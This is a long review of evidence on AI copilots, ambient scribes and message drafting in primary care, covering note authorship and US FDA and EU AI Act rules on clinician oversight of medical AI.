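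This is more hopeful than the Polish colonoscopy result, where doctors' unaided detection fell after AI was introduced. AI Consult lets clinicians try first and then flags possible errors, much as a supervisor would. A clinician who keeps seeing alerts about unnecessary antibiotics may stop prescribing them.

But the measure shows only that the AI flagged clinicians' drafts less often. Some clinicians may have learned to diagnose better, while others may have learned which details prevent a pop-up. To tell these apart, researchers would have to switch the tool off after several months and ask physicians to judge the clinicians' decisions. The clinicians who left the most visits in red also got worse towards the end of the study, so any learning did not extend to everyone.

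### A copilot that listens to the consultation

A copilot can also offer advice while the clinician is still asking questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

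Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. The gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6) may overstate the benefit in practice, because the cases were unusually hard and the doctors had no other references. On the easiest quarter of cases, the doctors did about eight percentage points worse with the copilot. This finding is tentative because the researchers chose the easy cases by how well unassisted doctors had done on them, and scores that are high partly by luck tend to be lower when measured again.

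The copilot also ran during consultations where doctors couldn't see its output, so researchers could measure how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis by themselves.

| AI's leading suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it, AI hidden | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it, AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

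Comparison with the hidden suggestions suggests that automation bias does not explain all 29 matching errors in the bottom row. Doctors made the same mistakes in 40% of such cases without seeing the AI's suggestions, so only about 17 percentage points could reflect the AI's influence. Cusacovich and colleagues found that this difference could be due to chance.

The top row makes over-reliance look more plausible. Seeing the AI's output raised agreement by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so doctors don't seem to have been selective about when to follow it. The published totals also imply that, when the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis was right in 14 of 47 cases with the AI hidden but only 6 of 51 with it visible. The numbers are small and the researchers did not plan this comparison, but the drop in correct diagnoses is a more direct warning of over-reliance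 than the matching errors.

### A chatbot that takes the history first

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that worked even earlier, before the appointment. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three groups, patients spoke to a chatbot called PreA, which took a history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds before the patient came in. In the third group, the specialist saw only the patient's age and sex beforehand.

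Appointments averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot by themselves and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it. To check whether the reports influenced the specialists, the researchers tested whether a computer program could identify from a doctor's notes which patients had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the AI's output.

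The evidence is weaker than that, because a doctor who copies a plausible diagnosis may write the same kind of note as one who works it out. Many notes were also blank. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases and rarely conflicted with it, but in most of the rest the doctor had recorded no diagnosis. Doctors' comments also suggest some influence. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

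A better test would have the chatbot interview every patient but show the report to only half the doctors. If the doctors who saw the report agreed with it more often, especially when it was wrong, that would show that it influenced them. The Spanish study could measure this because it ran the AI without letting doctors see its output.

### What clinics show and written cases can't

Testing an assistant in live care can show whether clinicians see its warnings in time to act. One patient died in each group of the 2025 study, and AI Consult had produced several red alerts in both cases. Those alerts would have counted as successes in a written test of the model. However, the control patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, had a clinician who could not see them. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen, treated early in the rollout when red alerts did not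 appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

It is harder to establish who was right in real clinics. When two physicians in the 2025 study rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable guide. Those who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had expected a prescription and got one.

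Serious harm is also rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in outcomes such as hospital admission or death.

Written cases avoid these problems because researchers can choose cases with known answers, insert errors and give the same case to many people. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with clinicians on 507 Kenyan scenarios, and physicians scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

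AI Consult's records could make some of that precision possible in live care, because they include what the clinician wrote before an alert, the alert itself and the final decision. If physicians judged all three in a sample of visits, Penda could calculate how often clinicians accept good corrections (RAIR) and how often they resist bad ones (RSR). Shadow mode would show how often clinicians correct themselves without seeing an alert.

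## Notes and care plans drafted by AI: who the author is

AI Consult comments on notes that clinicians have written, whereas a drafting tool writes the text for the clinician to correct and sign. An ambient scribe turns a recorded visit into a note, and a message tool drafts replies to patients' questions. Google's guardrailed AMIE interviews the patient itself and proposes a diagnosis and plan. With all three, clinicians sign text they mostly didn't write.

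### How much time scribes save

An ambient scribe records the conversation, transcribes it and uses a language model to write a structured draft. *Beyond human ears* reports that more than 7,000 physicians in one large health system used scribes in over 2.5 million visits in 14 months. Use is lower in Britain, where 14% of 1,003 GPs who answered an August 2025 survey had a scribe, according to *Ambient AI in Primary Care*.

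In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another AI scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX made no significant difference. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If all of the 23-second difference came from those visits, Nabla saved nearly 80 seconds each time a physician used it.

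*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a larger time saving at the University of Wisconsin, where 66 clinicians began using Abridge's scribe in three randomly assigned waves. With the scribe, they spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day, an estimate made after the researchers removed some outliers that their own data processing had introduced. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, although they rated their own exhaustion and knew they had the tool.

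*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that a non-randomised study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres found a similar saving of 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* adds that only 32% of the scribe users turned the tool on for more than half of their visits.

Time saved is an ambiguous measure of success, though, because a clinician who stops checking the drafts also spends less time on notes.

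### What scribes get wrong and what clinicians change

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at UC Davis to rate an AI scribe's draft notes of their own visits. Of the 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained something invented, and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

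The physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes in two months. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of these contained a potentially serious error. The true number could be higher, because the ratings include only errors that the physicians noticed.

Error rates per sentence can look much lower than rates per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. At that rate, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one invention, if the errors occur independently. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment.

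Clinicians still seem to write better notes than AI scribes. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* describes a study by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Blinded raters gave the scribes' notes lower scores. The clinicians may have taken more care than they could between real appointments, so the gap could be smaller in a busy clinic.

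Many clinicians change little in a draft. In the 960 UC Davis notes for which the vendor could report edits, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they signed 14.9% of the notes without edits. Some of those drafts may have needed none, so an unedited note does not prove that nobody read it. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which is hard to explain by differences in the drafts alone.

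*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) examined what doctors changed in 248 notes at a Melbourne hospital. A typical draft had 168 words, and the doctor added 50 and deleted none. Automated comparison with the transcripts showed that about 83% of the 872 additions restored something said in the recording. The other 17% were not in the recording, so only the doctor could have supplied them.

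Clinicians probably catch most errors but not all. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Language models may be harder to check because they can write a plausible sentence about something that never happened, while older software tends to produce wrong words. Cardiologists describe both kinds of error in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. Their scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch for "plant care", which any reader would notice. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment.

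Omissions are harder still to catch, since the clinician has to remember something that isn't on the page.

### Replies to patients

Message tools draft an answer when a patient writes to the clinic. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. Evaluators often rated the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies, and several studies found them more empathetic. In real clinics, however, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt their workload had fallen.

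A clinician who lightly edits such a draft is therefore likely to send a longer, warmer message than they would have written themselves. The warmth raises a question of authorship that a visit note seldom does. A patient who reads "I'm sorry, this must be frightening" takes it as the doctor's own sympathy, but the sentence can be sincere only if the doctor has read it and means it.

Readers can't reliably tell whether a doctor or an AI wrote a reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals judged ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors', so a reply that a doctor wrote may still be mistaken for an AI's.

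Researchers often measure editing by counting the characters or words changed, which does not show how many errors remain. A doctor who rewrites the greeting but misses a wrong dose may get the same score as one who corrects the dose. It would be better to plant errors in some drafts, as the Lahore researchers did with diagnostic advice, and count how many reach the patient. Errors matter more in a message to a patient than in a visit note, because the patient may act on the message before any other clinician sees it.

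### Guardrailed AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that may not give patients individual medical advice. It works in four steps:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. A separate program checks each message and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or recommendation.
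2. The AI writes a note with the history, findings, assessment and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician reads these beside the full transcript and can edit everything except the transcript.
4. The physician either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The physician doesn't have to be available during the interview, so one physician could review cases from many interviews when convenient.

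The researchers compared AMIE with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restrictions. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one for AMIE and both groups. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers told these overseers to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

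| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Raters approved the overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

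AMIE did best on diagnosis and overall quality, but the comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, because they normally examine patients, explain their thinking as they go and don't work by text. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians partly because they were more used to this kind of restricted interview. An AI also judged which diagnoses were correct.

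The overseers spent slightly longer on AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because AMIE's notes were wordier. Their review took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full consultation by text in an earlier AMIE study. That comparison is not randomised. Typing also slows a consultation, so the saving over a spoken visit could be much smaller.

The overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Overseers approved 93.3% of AMIE's messages, but the raters considered their handling of the case appropriate only half of the time. The most common problem was that overseers had not edited the notes properly. Some of the apparent harm may have arisen because the raters preferred fuller notes, and overseers often shortened AMIE's. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that a physician's approval made AMIE's diagnoses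 more accurate.

### Writing, endorsing and answering for a text

Writing a note means choosing its content and words. Endorsing it means judging it accurate and adopting it as one's own view. Being answerable for it means being accountable for its errors. A doctor who signs an AI draft without reading it is answerable for a text they neither wrote nor endorsed. The AI wrote the text but can't be answerable for it, because it has no licence to lose and owes the patient no duty.

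Even before AI, clinicians rarely wrote every word of their notes themselves. Of the 66 clinicians in the Wisconsin trial, 56 had used templates and 12 had used human scribes. So the loss from AI drafting depends on what the note is for, and a clinical note has at least four uses.

A note that a clinician edits rather than writes can still serve as a record of findings if the clinician who signs it was in the room and checks the draft against memory. The clinician overseeing AMIE never met the patient. The transcript contains everything the patient typed, but it can't show that the patient looked ill or that the AI should have asked another question.

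A note also shows the writer's reasoning, which is at greater risk when the doctor edits a draft. A doctor who has to write out why the diagnosis is pneumonia may notice that the reasons don't fit, while one who edits a draft only has to find it acceptable.

With scribes, though, much of the reasoning still seems to come from the doctor. In Melbourne, 95.5% of what doctors added to the "impression", the part of the note that gives their view of the case, was already in the transcript because they had said it aloud, but the AI had left it out. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they more often added expressions of uncertainty than removed them. Adding "possible" to a diagnosis changes the meaning of the note. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized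 Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians replaced everyday words with medical ones, and that these changes were concentrated in the sections that contain narrative reasoning, though replacing words is weak evidence of thought.

AMIE does the initial reasoning, but overseers sometimes deleted its justification for the diagnoses to shorten the note. The signed record could then contain a diagnosis with neither the AI's nor the physician's reasons for it.

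Of the purposes a clinical note serves, informing colleagues may suffer least when AI writes the draft. Raters found the records from AMIE's cases sufficient for later care 80.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% and 75.0% for the two groups of clinicians. But a colleague could take "no leg swelling" to mean that somebody looked at the legs, when the AI may have invented the phrase.

Finally, a note serves as evidence, and AI drafting may make it better evidence for billing. In Wisconsin, the diagnoses in notes written with the scribe matched the final bill better than those in other notes, scoring 6.87 out of 10 compared with 5.94. But a signed draft is weaker evidence of what the doctor thought, because a reader can't tell which sentences the doctor considered and which the doctor merely left in place.

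### Is a signature enough?

One view is that signing an AI-drafted note is enough to make a clinician its author. Senior doctors have long signed notes by trainees and scribes, and patients are protected because one identifiable person accepts responsibility for the whole text. Having to answer for errors gives that person a reason to look for them. They can then use their professional judgement to decide how to check, and a doctor who knows that a scribe handles routine visits well may reasonably skim those notes.

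The opposing view is that sign-off without real review is empty. Colleagues and patients rely on a signature because they think it means a clinician has checked the text. If nobody has, the signature shows them whom to blame but gives them no more reason to believe the note. A trainee's note also differs from an AI's because the trainee saw the patient, can explain what they wrote and may remember the case when the supervisor asks.

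The two views disagree mainly about what a signature is for. The first is right that signing settles who is answerable, whatever the legal consequences. But the evidence supports the second on whether the text is reliable. AMIE's overseers were told to act as if they were responsible, and they took time over each case, yet raters often found their edits inadequate. Having a reason to check the text did not make them good at checking it. They might have been more careful with real patients, but they would also have had other patients waiting.

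A hospital could preserve more of its clinicians' own reasoning by asking them to type or dictate the main diagnosis, the reason for it and the most important next step before they open the AI draft. This might take 20 seconds and, as in Stanford's AI-second workflow, would leave a record of the clinician's own view. The Melbourne transcripts suggest that many doctors already say their impression aloud. Nobody has shown that this would reduce errors, but the signer would at least be the author of the most important part.

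### Following one note from recording to signature

An audit trail keeps each version of a note, so a reviewer can see who contributed what. Akhlaghi and colleagues had most of this record for every visit: the transcript, the AI's draft and the final note. The example below is invented, but several of its errors resemble ones the UC Davis physicians found. A man sees his doctor about a painful ankle, and the AI produces a 240-word draft.

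| Subject | Recording | AI's draft | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | Doctor advises against it because of a past ulcer | Start aspirin for ankle pain | Avoid aspirin because of previous ulcer |
| Weight | Patient mentions losing 5 kg without trying | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anxiety drug | Patient's wife takes sertraline | Patient takes sertraline | Patient takes sertraline |
| Examination | Silence | No swelling | Mild swelling, outer side |
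| Diagnosis | Doctor thinks it is a sprain | Ankle sprain | Probable ankle sprain; consider gout if no better in two weeks |

A reviewer would start by comparing the draft with the signed note. The doctor made three useful corrections, so the signature reflected some review. The doctor typed about 20 words, or 8% of the draft's length. That is close to the UC Davis median, so a hospital that monitored only the amount of editing would see nothing unusual.

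The recording shows two errors that the doctor missed. The sertraline error could mislead a colleague who later prescribes a drug that interacts with sertraline. The omission of the weight loss is more serious because weight loss can be a sign of cancer, and comparing the draft with the final note could not have revealed the omission.

The doctor examined the ankle in silence, so the recording doesn't show whether it was swollen, and only the doctor knows. Gout appears in neither the recording nor the draft, which makes it the clearest sign of the doctor's independent judgement.

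Suppose the computer's log shows that the doctor signed the draft 50 seconds after opening it. At the average speeds that Akhlaghi and colleagues used, typing 20 words takes about 23 seconds and reading 240 words takes about a minute, so the doctor probably didn't read the whole draft. A longer time would not have proved careful reading, though, because the doctor could have opened the note and then answered the phone.

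The doctor wrote the lines on aspirin and swelling and part of the diagnosis, but probably never endorsed the line on sertraline. The doctor is still accountable for all of them, and for the omission of the weight loss.

A trail like this needs the audio as well as the transcript. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, none of the six scribes tested consistently produced error-free transcripts. The trail should also record the software version because, as Afshar and Baumann point out, the vendor can change a scribe without notice. Keeping recordings creates a privacy risk, and listening to all of them would take more time than the scribe saves. A hospital could instead keep recordings for a limited period and check a random sample of notes against them, including some that clinicians signed unedited.

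### What patients and signers need to know

Most patients accept an AI scribe when asked. Fewer than 10% declined at UCLA, and only 22 patients (0.08%) did in Wisconsin. Differences in how staff asked may explain the gap. In interviews, Wisconsin patients described their clinicians as more attentive and the notes as clearer, but only 20 of the 856 invited took part, and those who disliked the scribe may have chosen not to.

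A patient who agrees to a recording may not know how the clinic will use it. They may expect a transcript when the software is also drafting the assessment and plan. A patient who receives a message may not know that AI was involved at all, and the authorship experiment suggests that they couldn't tell from the text. A useful disclosure would state what the AI drafted and whether a named clinician reviewed it before it was sent. "Dr Khan reviewed this reply, which AI helped to draft" is more informative than a general notice that the clinic uses AI, provided that Dr Khan did review it.

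Colleagues need to know that AI drafted a note, too. The Melbourne hospital's ethics committee required a label at the beginning and end of every AI-generated note. The label warns the next doctor to be careful, but it doesn't show which sentences the AI wrote and which the doctor corrected or added. Software could mark the doctor's additions, at least for readers who want to check.

Researchers give consistent advice to clinicians who sign AI drafts. The Veterans study's researchers conclude that AI notes are drafts that need a clinician's review, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter*. John Mafi, senior author of the UCLA trial, asks for "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". The cardiologists who found the chemotherapy advice say clinicians are fully responsible for whatever they sign.

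A clinician with only a minute to check a draft could recall the patient's main concerns before reading it, because omissions were the most common error at UC Davis and the draft gives no sign of them. The clinician could then check the medicines and doses, whether each statement describes the patient's own history or someone else's, any examination finding that nobody spoke aloud, and every instruction in the plan.

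## US and EU rules on keeping a clinician able to check the AI

To check an AI's recommendation, a clinician needs time and something to check it against. US law exempts some software from medical-device regulation if it lets clinicians do this. The EU's AI Act puts most medical AI under strict rules, including that people must be able to oversee it. Neither law requires a clinician to check any particular recommendation.

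### The US exemption

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and its developer may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions. The examples in the table come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets the law.

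| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals. | It uses a radiologist's written report. | It measures a suspicious spot on the scan. |
| 2. It works from medical information about the patient, or from sources such as guidelines and published studies. | It uses a potassium result in the record. | It uses glucose readings that a monitor sends every 30 minutes. |
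| 3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to them. | It ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat. | It calculates insulin doses for patients to use themselves. |
| 4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. | It lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient fits the guideline. | It ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies. |

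The first condition rules out many of the copilots with the strongest evidence. Detection aids for mammograms and colonoscopies analyse images, so they count as devices even if a doctor can easily check what they mark. A chat assistant that works from typed text may qualify for the exemption, but only if it is meant for professionals. The government can also withdraw the exemption from software it finds reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

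### What the clinician must be able to review

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians:

- the product's purpose, and the patients and professionals it is for
- the information it needs about a patient, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how it works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- the facts about each patient that bear on the recommendation, including any that are missing.

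In two of its examples, the FDA classifies programs by what they disclose, without considering which gives better advice. One program ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, both by comparing the patient with a database of clinical studies. The cancer program is exempt because it provides the full studies, summarises how strong each one is and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it provides neither the full studies nor the closest matches.

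In a third example, a program suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program is also a device because clinicians can't see which facts it used, which of them mattered most, or whether the developer tested it on separate cases.

An exempt product could be less accurate than a regulated one, because the exemption relies on clinicians to catch bad advice before it harms a patient. Relying on them is reasonable only if they can recognise bad advice from what the software shows them.

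The condition also depends on what the developer intends. The software must be "intended for the purpose of enabling" review, but the developer doesn't have to prove that clinicians carry it out. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets the condition. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, Evans and Ossorio (2018) asked whether this standard was workable and whether software could give explanations a doctor would understand.

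### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, and on 29 January it issued a slightly corrected version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions Congress had not written into the law and so held back innovation.

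The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software failed the third condition if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. Developers therefore had a reason to display a list even when one option was clearly best. A single specific answer still fails the condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic or estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease.

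The developer first judges whether only one option is appropriate, and that judgement can be debatable. In one of the FDA's examples, the software recommends either a surgeon or conservative treatment for a patient with chronic back pain, and doctors may well disagree about which is right. A single answer might also stop clinicians from thinking of alternatives, but lists don't reliably prevent this. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when GPT-4 ranked five diagnoses than when it gave one. The FDA has probably given up little protection by no longer insisting on lists.

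Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the overall framework as intact. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls the changes more than minor and finds it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. The four conditions have not changed, but the FDA now enforces them less strictly and could reverse that policy without a new law.

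The FDA has changed its treatment of urgent decisions less. In 2022 it considered urgency a reason for software to fail both the third and fourth conditions. Its general explanation of the third condition no longer mentions urgency, although several of its examples still do. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is therefore still a device, even if it uses the same information as one that estimates long-term risk.

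The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a clinician must act quickly. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a senator asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed. The 2026 guidance cites one source for the claim, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The claim is plausible, but the Lahore trials and the CORA study can't confirm it because they didn't vary how much time physicians had.

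The guidance does not mention language models. It refers to AI only as one of several methods that a developer might have to describe. Developers of chat assistants must therefore apply the general conditions, some of which fit poorly. A company can't easily describe a model's vast training data in a way that lets a doctor judge whether it represents their patients. The model's explanation may also not reflect how it reached its answer. An assistant that cites guidelines at least gives the clinician something to read, but the guidance doesn't settle whether that is enough. More specific rules may follow, since the FDA has received hundreds of comments on how to approach generative AI in medical devices, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

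### Two invented products

Suppose an AI treatment adviser helps family doctors choose a drug for type 2 diabetes. It reads the patient's diagnosis, blood results and current medicines, then ranks three drugs. Beside each drug, it shows the relevant guideline passage, the patient's results that match it, and a note that the patient's last kidney test was 14 months ago.

The adviser meets the first three conditions. It shows its sources and reasoning, but to meet the fourth, the developer should also explain how it built and tested the software. If the developer does so, the adviser is exempt.

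The second product is a risk score for emergency departments. It reads a patient's temperature, blood pressure and blood results. If it detects probable sepsis, it sounds an alarm and displays "Sepsis risk: 87%" with no explanation. This product counts as a device, and the FDA gives a very similar example, which fails the third and fourth conditions.

Adding an explanation to the sepsis score would not exempt it, because the clinician would still have too little time to review it. The table shows how the two features combine, assuming the software meets the other conditions.

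| | Shows the basis for its advice | Shows only the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician has time to review** | Exempt, or free from enforcement if it gives the only appropriate option | Device |
| **Emergency** | Device | Device |

Treating all emergency software as a device makes sense. A doctor can't study the evidence while a patient deteriorates, so someone needs to test the score beforehand. Hospitals were already using the sepsis model that did poorly in an independent test, which shows why the testing should come first. Software classed as a device is still allowed, but its developer can't avoid the rules by adding explanations.

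The treatment adviser is harder to judge. It might cite a guideline passage on diabetes that applies only to patients with healthy kidneys, and recommend the wrong drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The doctor could catch this by reading the passage carefully, but a citation can make wrong advice more persuasive, as it seemed to do in the CORA study. The exemption also means the FDA need not have tested the adviser first.

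### What the provider must build

The AI Act applies its strictest duties only to "high-risk" AI. Most medical AI qualifies because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The main exceptions are some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Unlike US rules, EU rules don't exempt software because it explains its output well.

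Article 14 of the Act applies to the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
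- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify some for the hospital to put in place, or both. The provider of the sepsis score, for example, might display the readings behind each alarm, add a button for overruling it, and tell hospitals to have a nurse repeat any doubtful measurement.

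Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. But the provider only has to enable people to stay aware of it, which is much easier than preventing it. A warning in the manual might be enough. The physicians in the first Lahore trial had learned how to check AI output, but errors in the advice still lowered their scores.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. Workload is one example of context, since a provider that warns doctors not to trust the software too much still can't give them more time with each patient.

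The Act requires an actual check for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Requiring two doctors to verify every AI suggestion would be impractical, but this rule shows that lawmakers can require people to check an AI's output as well as require that they be able to.

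### What the hospital must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if the system may be dangerous. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

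The requirement for authority could matter a great deal, because a nurse who knows that an alarm is false but needs a senior doctor's permission to dismiss it can't oversee the system. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check the AI's output, although the Article does not mention time. A hospital could use logs to count how often clinicians overrule the AI, but it would need to review patients' records to find out whether the clinicians were right.

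Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them, but only for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The duty therefore doesn't generally cover medical devices, so a patient may not know that AI influenced their treatment.

### When the EU duties apply

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

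The amendments also let the European Commission limit duties in the AI Act that duplicate requirements in device law. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to regulate AI devices through device law alone, but the member states' preference for applying both laws prevailed.

That could still change before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law under which Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would instead have to write AI requirements into the rules under device law (Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*). On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements, but asked for rules on human oversight of high-risk devices in health institutions (Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*).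 The Council of the EU expects the Parliament to vote early in 2027.

Whether moving the duties into device law weakens them depends largely on the new wording. Gilbert, an expert quoted by Medical Device Network, argues that medical devices need Article 14's human oversight requirements and that these should not be delayed for long.

### How the two approaches differ

| | US exemption | EU Articles 14 and 26 |
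|---|---|---|
| Role of the clinician's ability to check | Helps software to avoid device regulation | Is a requirement for high-risk AI |
| Who has duties | Developer | Provider and hospital |
| Urgent decisions | No exemption | Safeguards must suit the risk and context |
| Automation bias | A reason to regulate software for urgent decisions | People overseeing the AI must be able to stay aware of it |
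| Must a clinician check each recommendation? | No | No |

The US exemption gives developers a strong commercial reason to show the basis for their software's advice, but it imposes no duties on hospitals. The EU rules do give hospitals duties, and hospitals decide who checks the AI and how busy those people are. The EU rules also apply to software that clinicians can easily check, so developers gain less from making a product especially clear.

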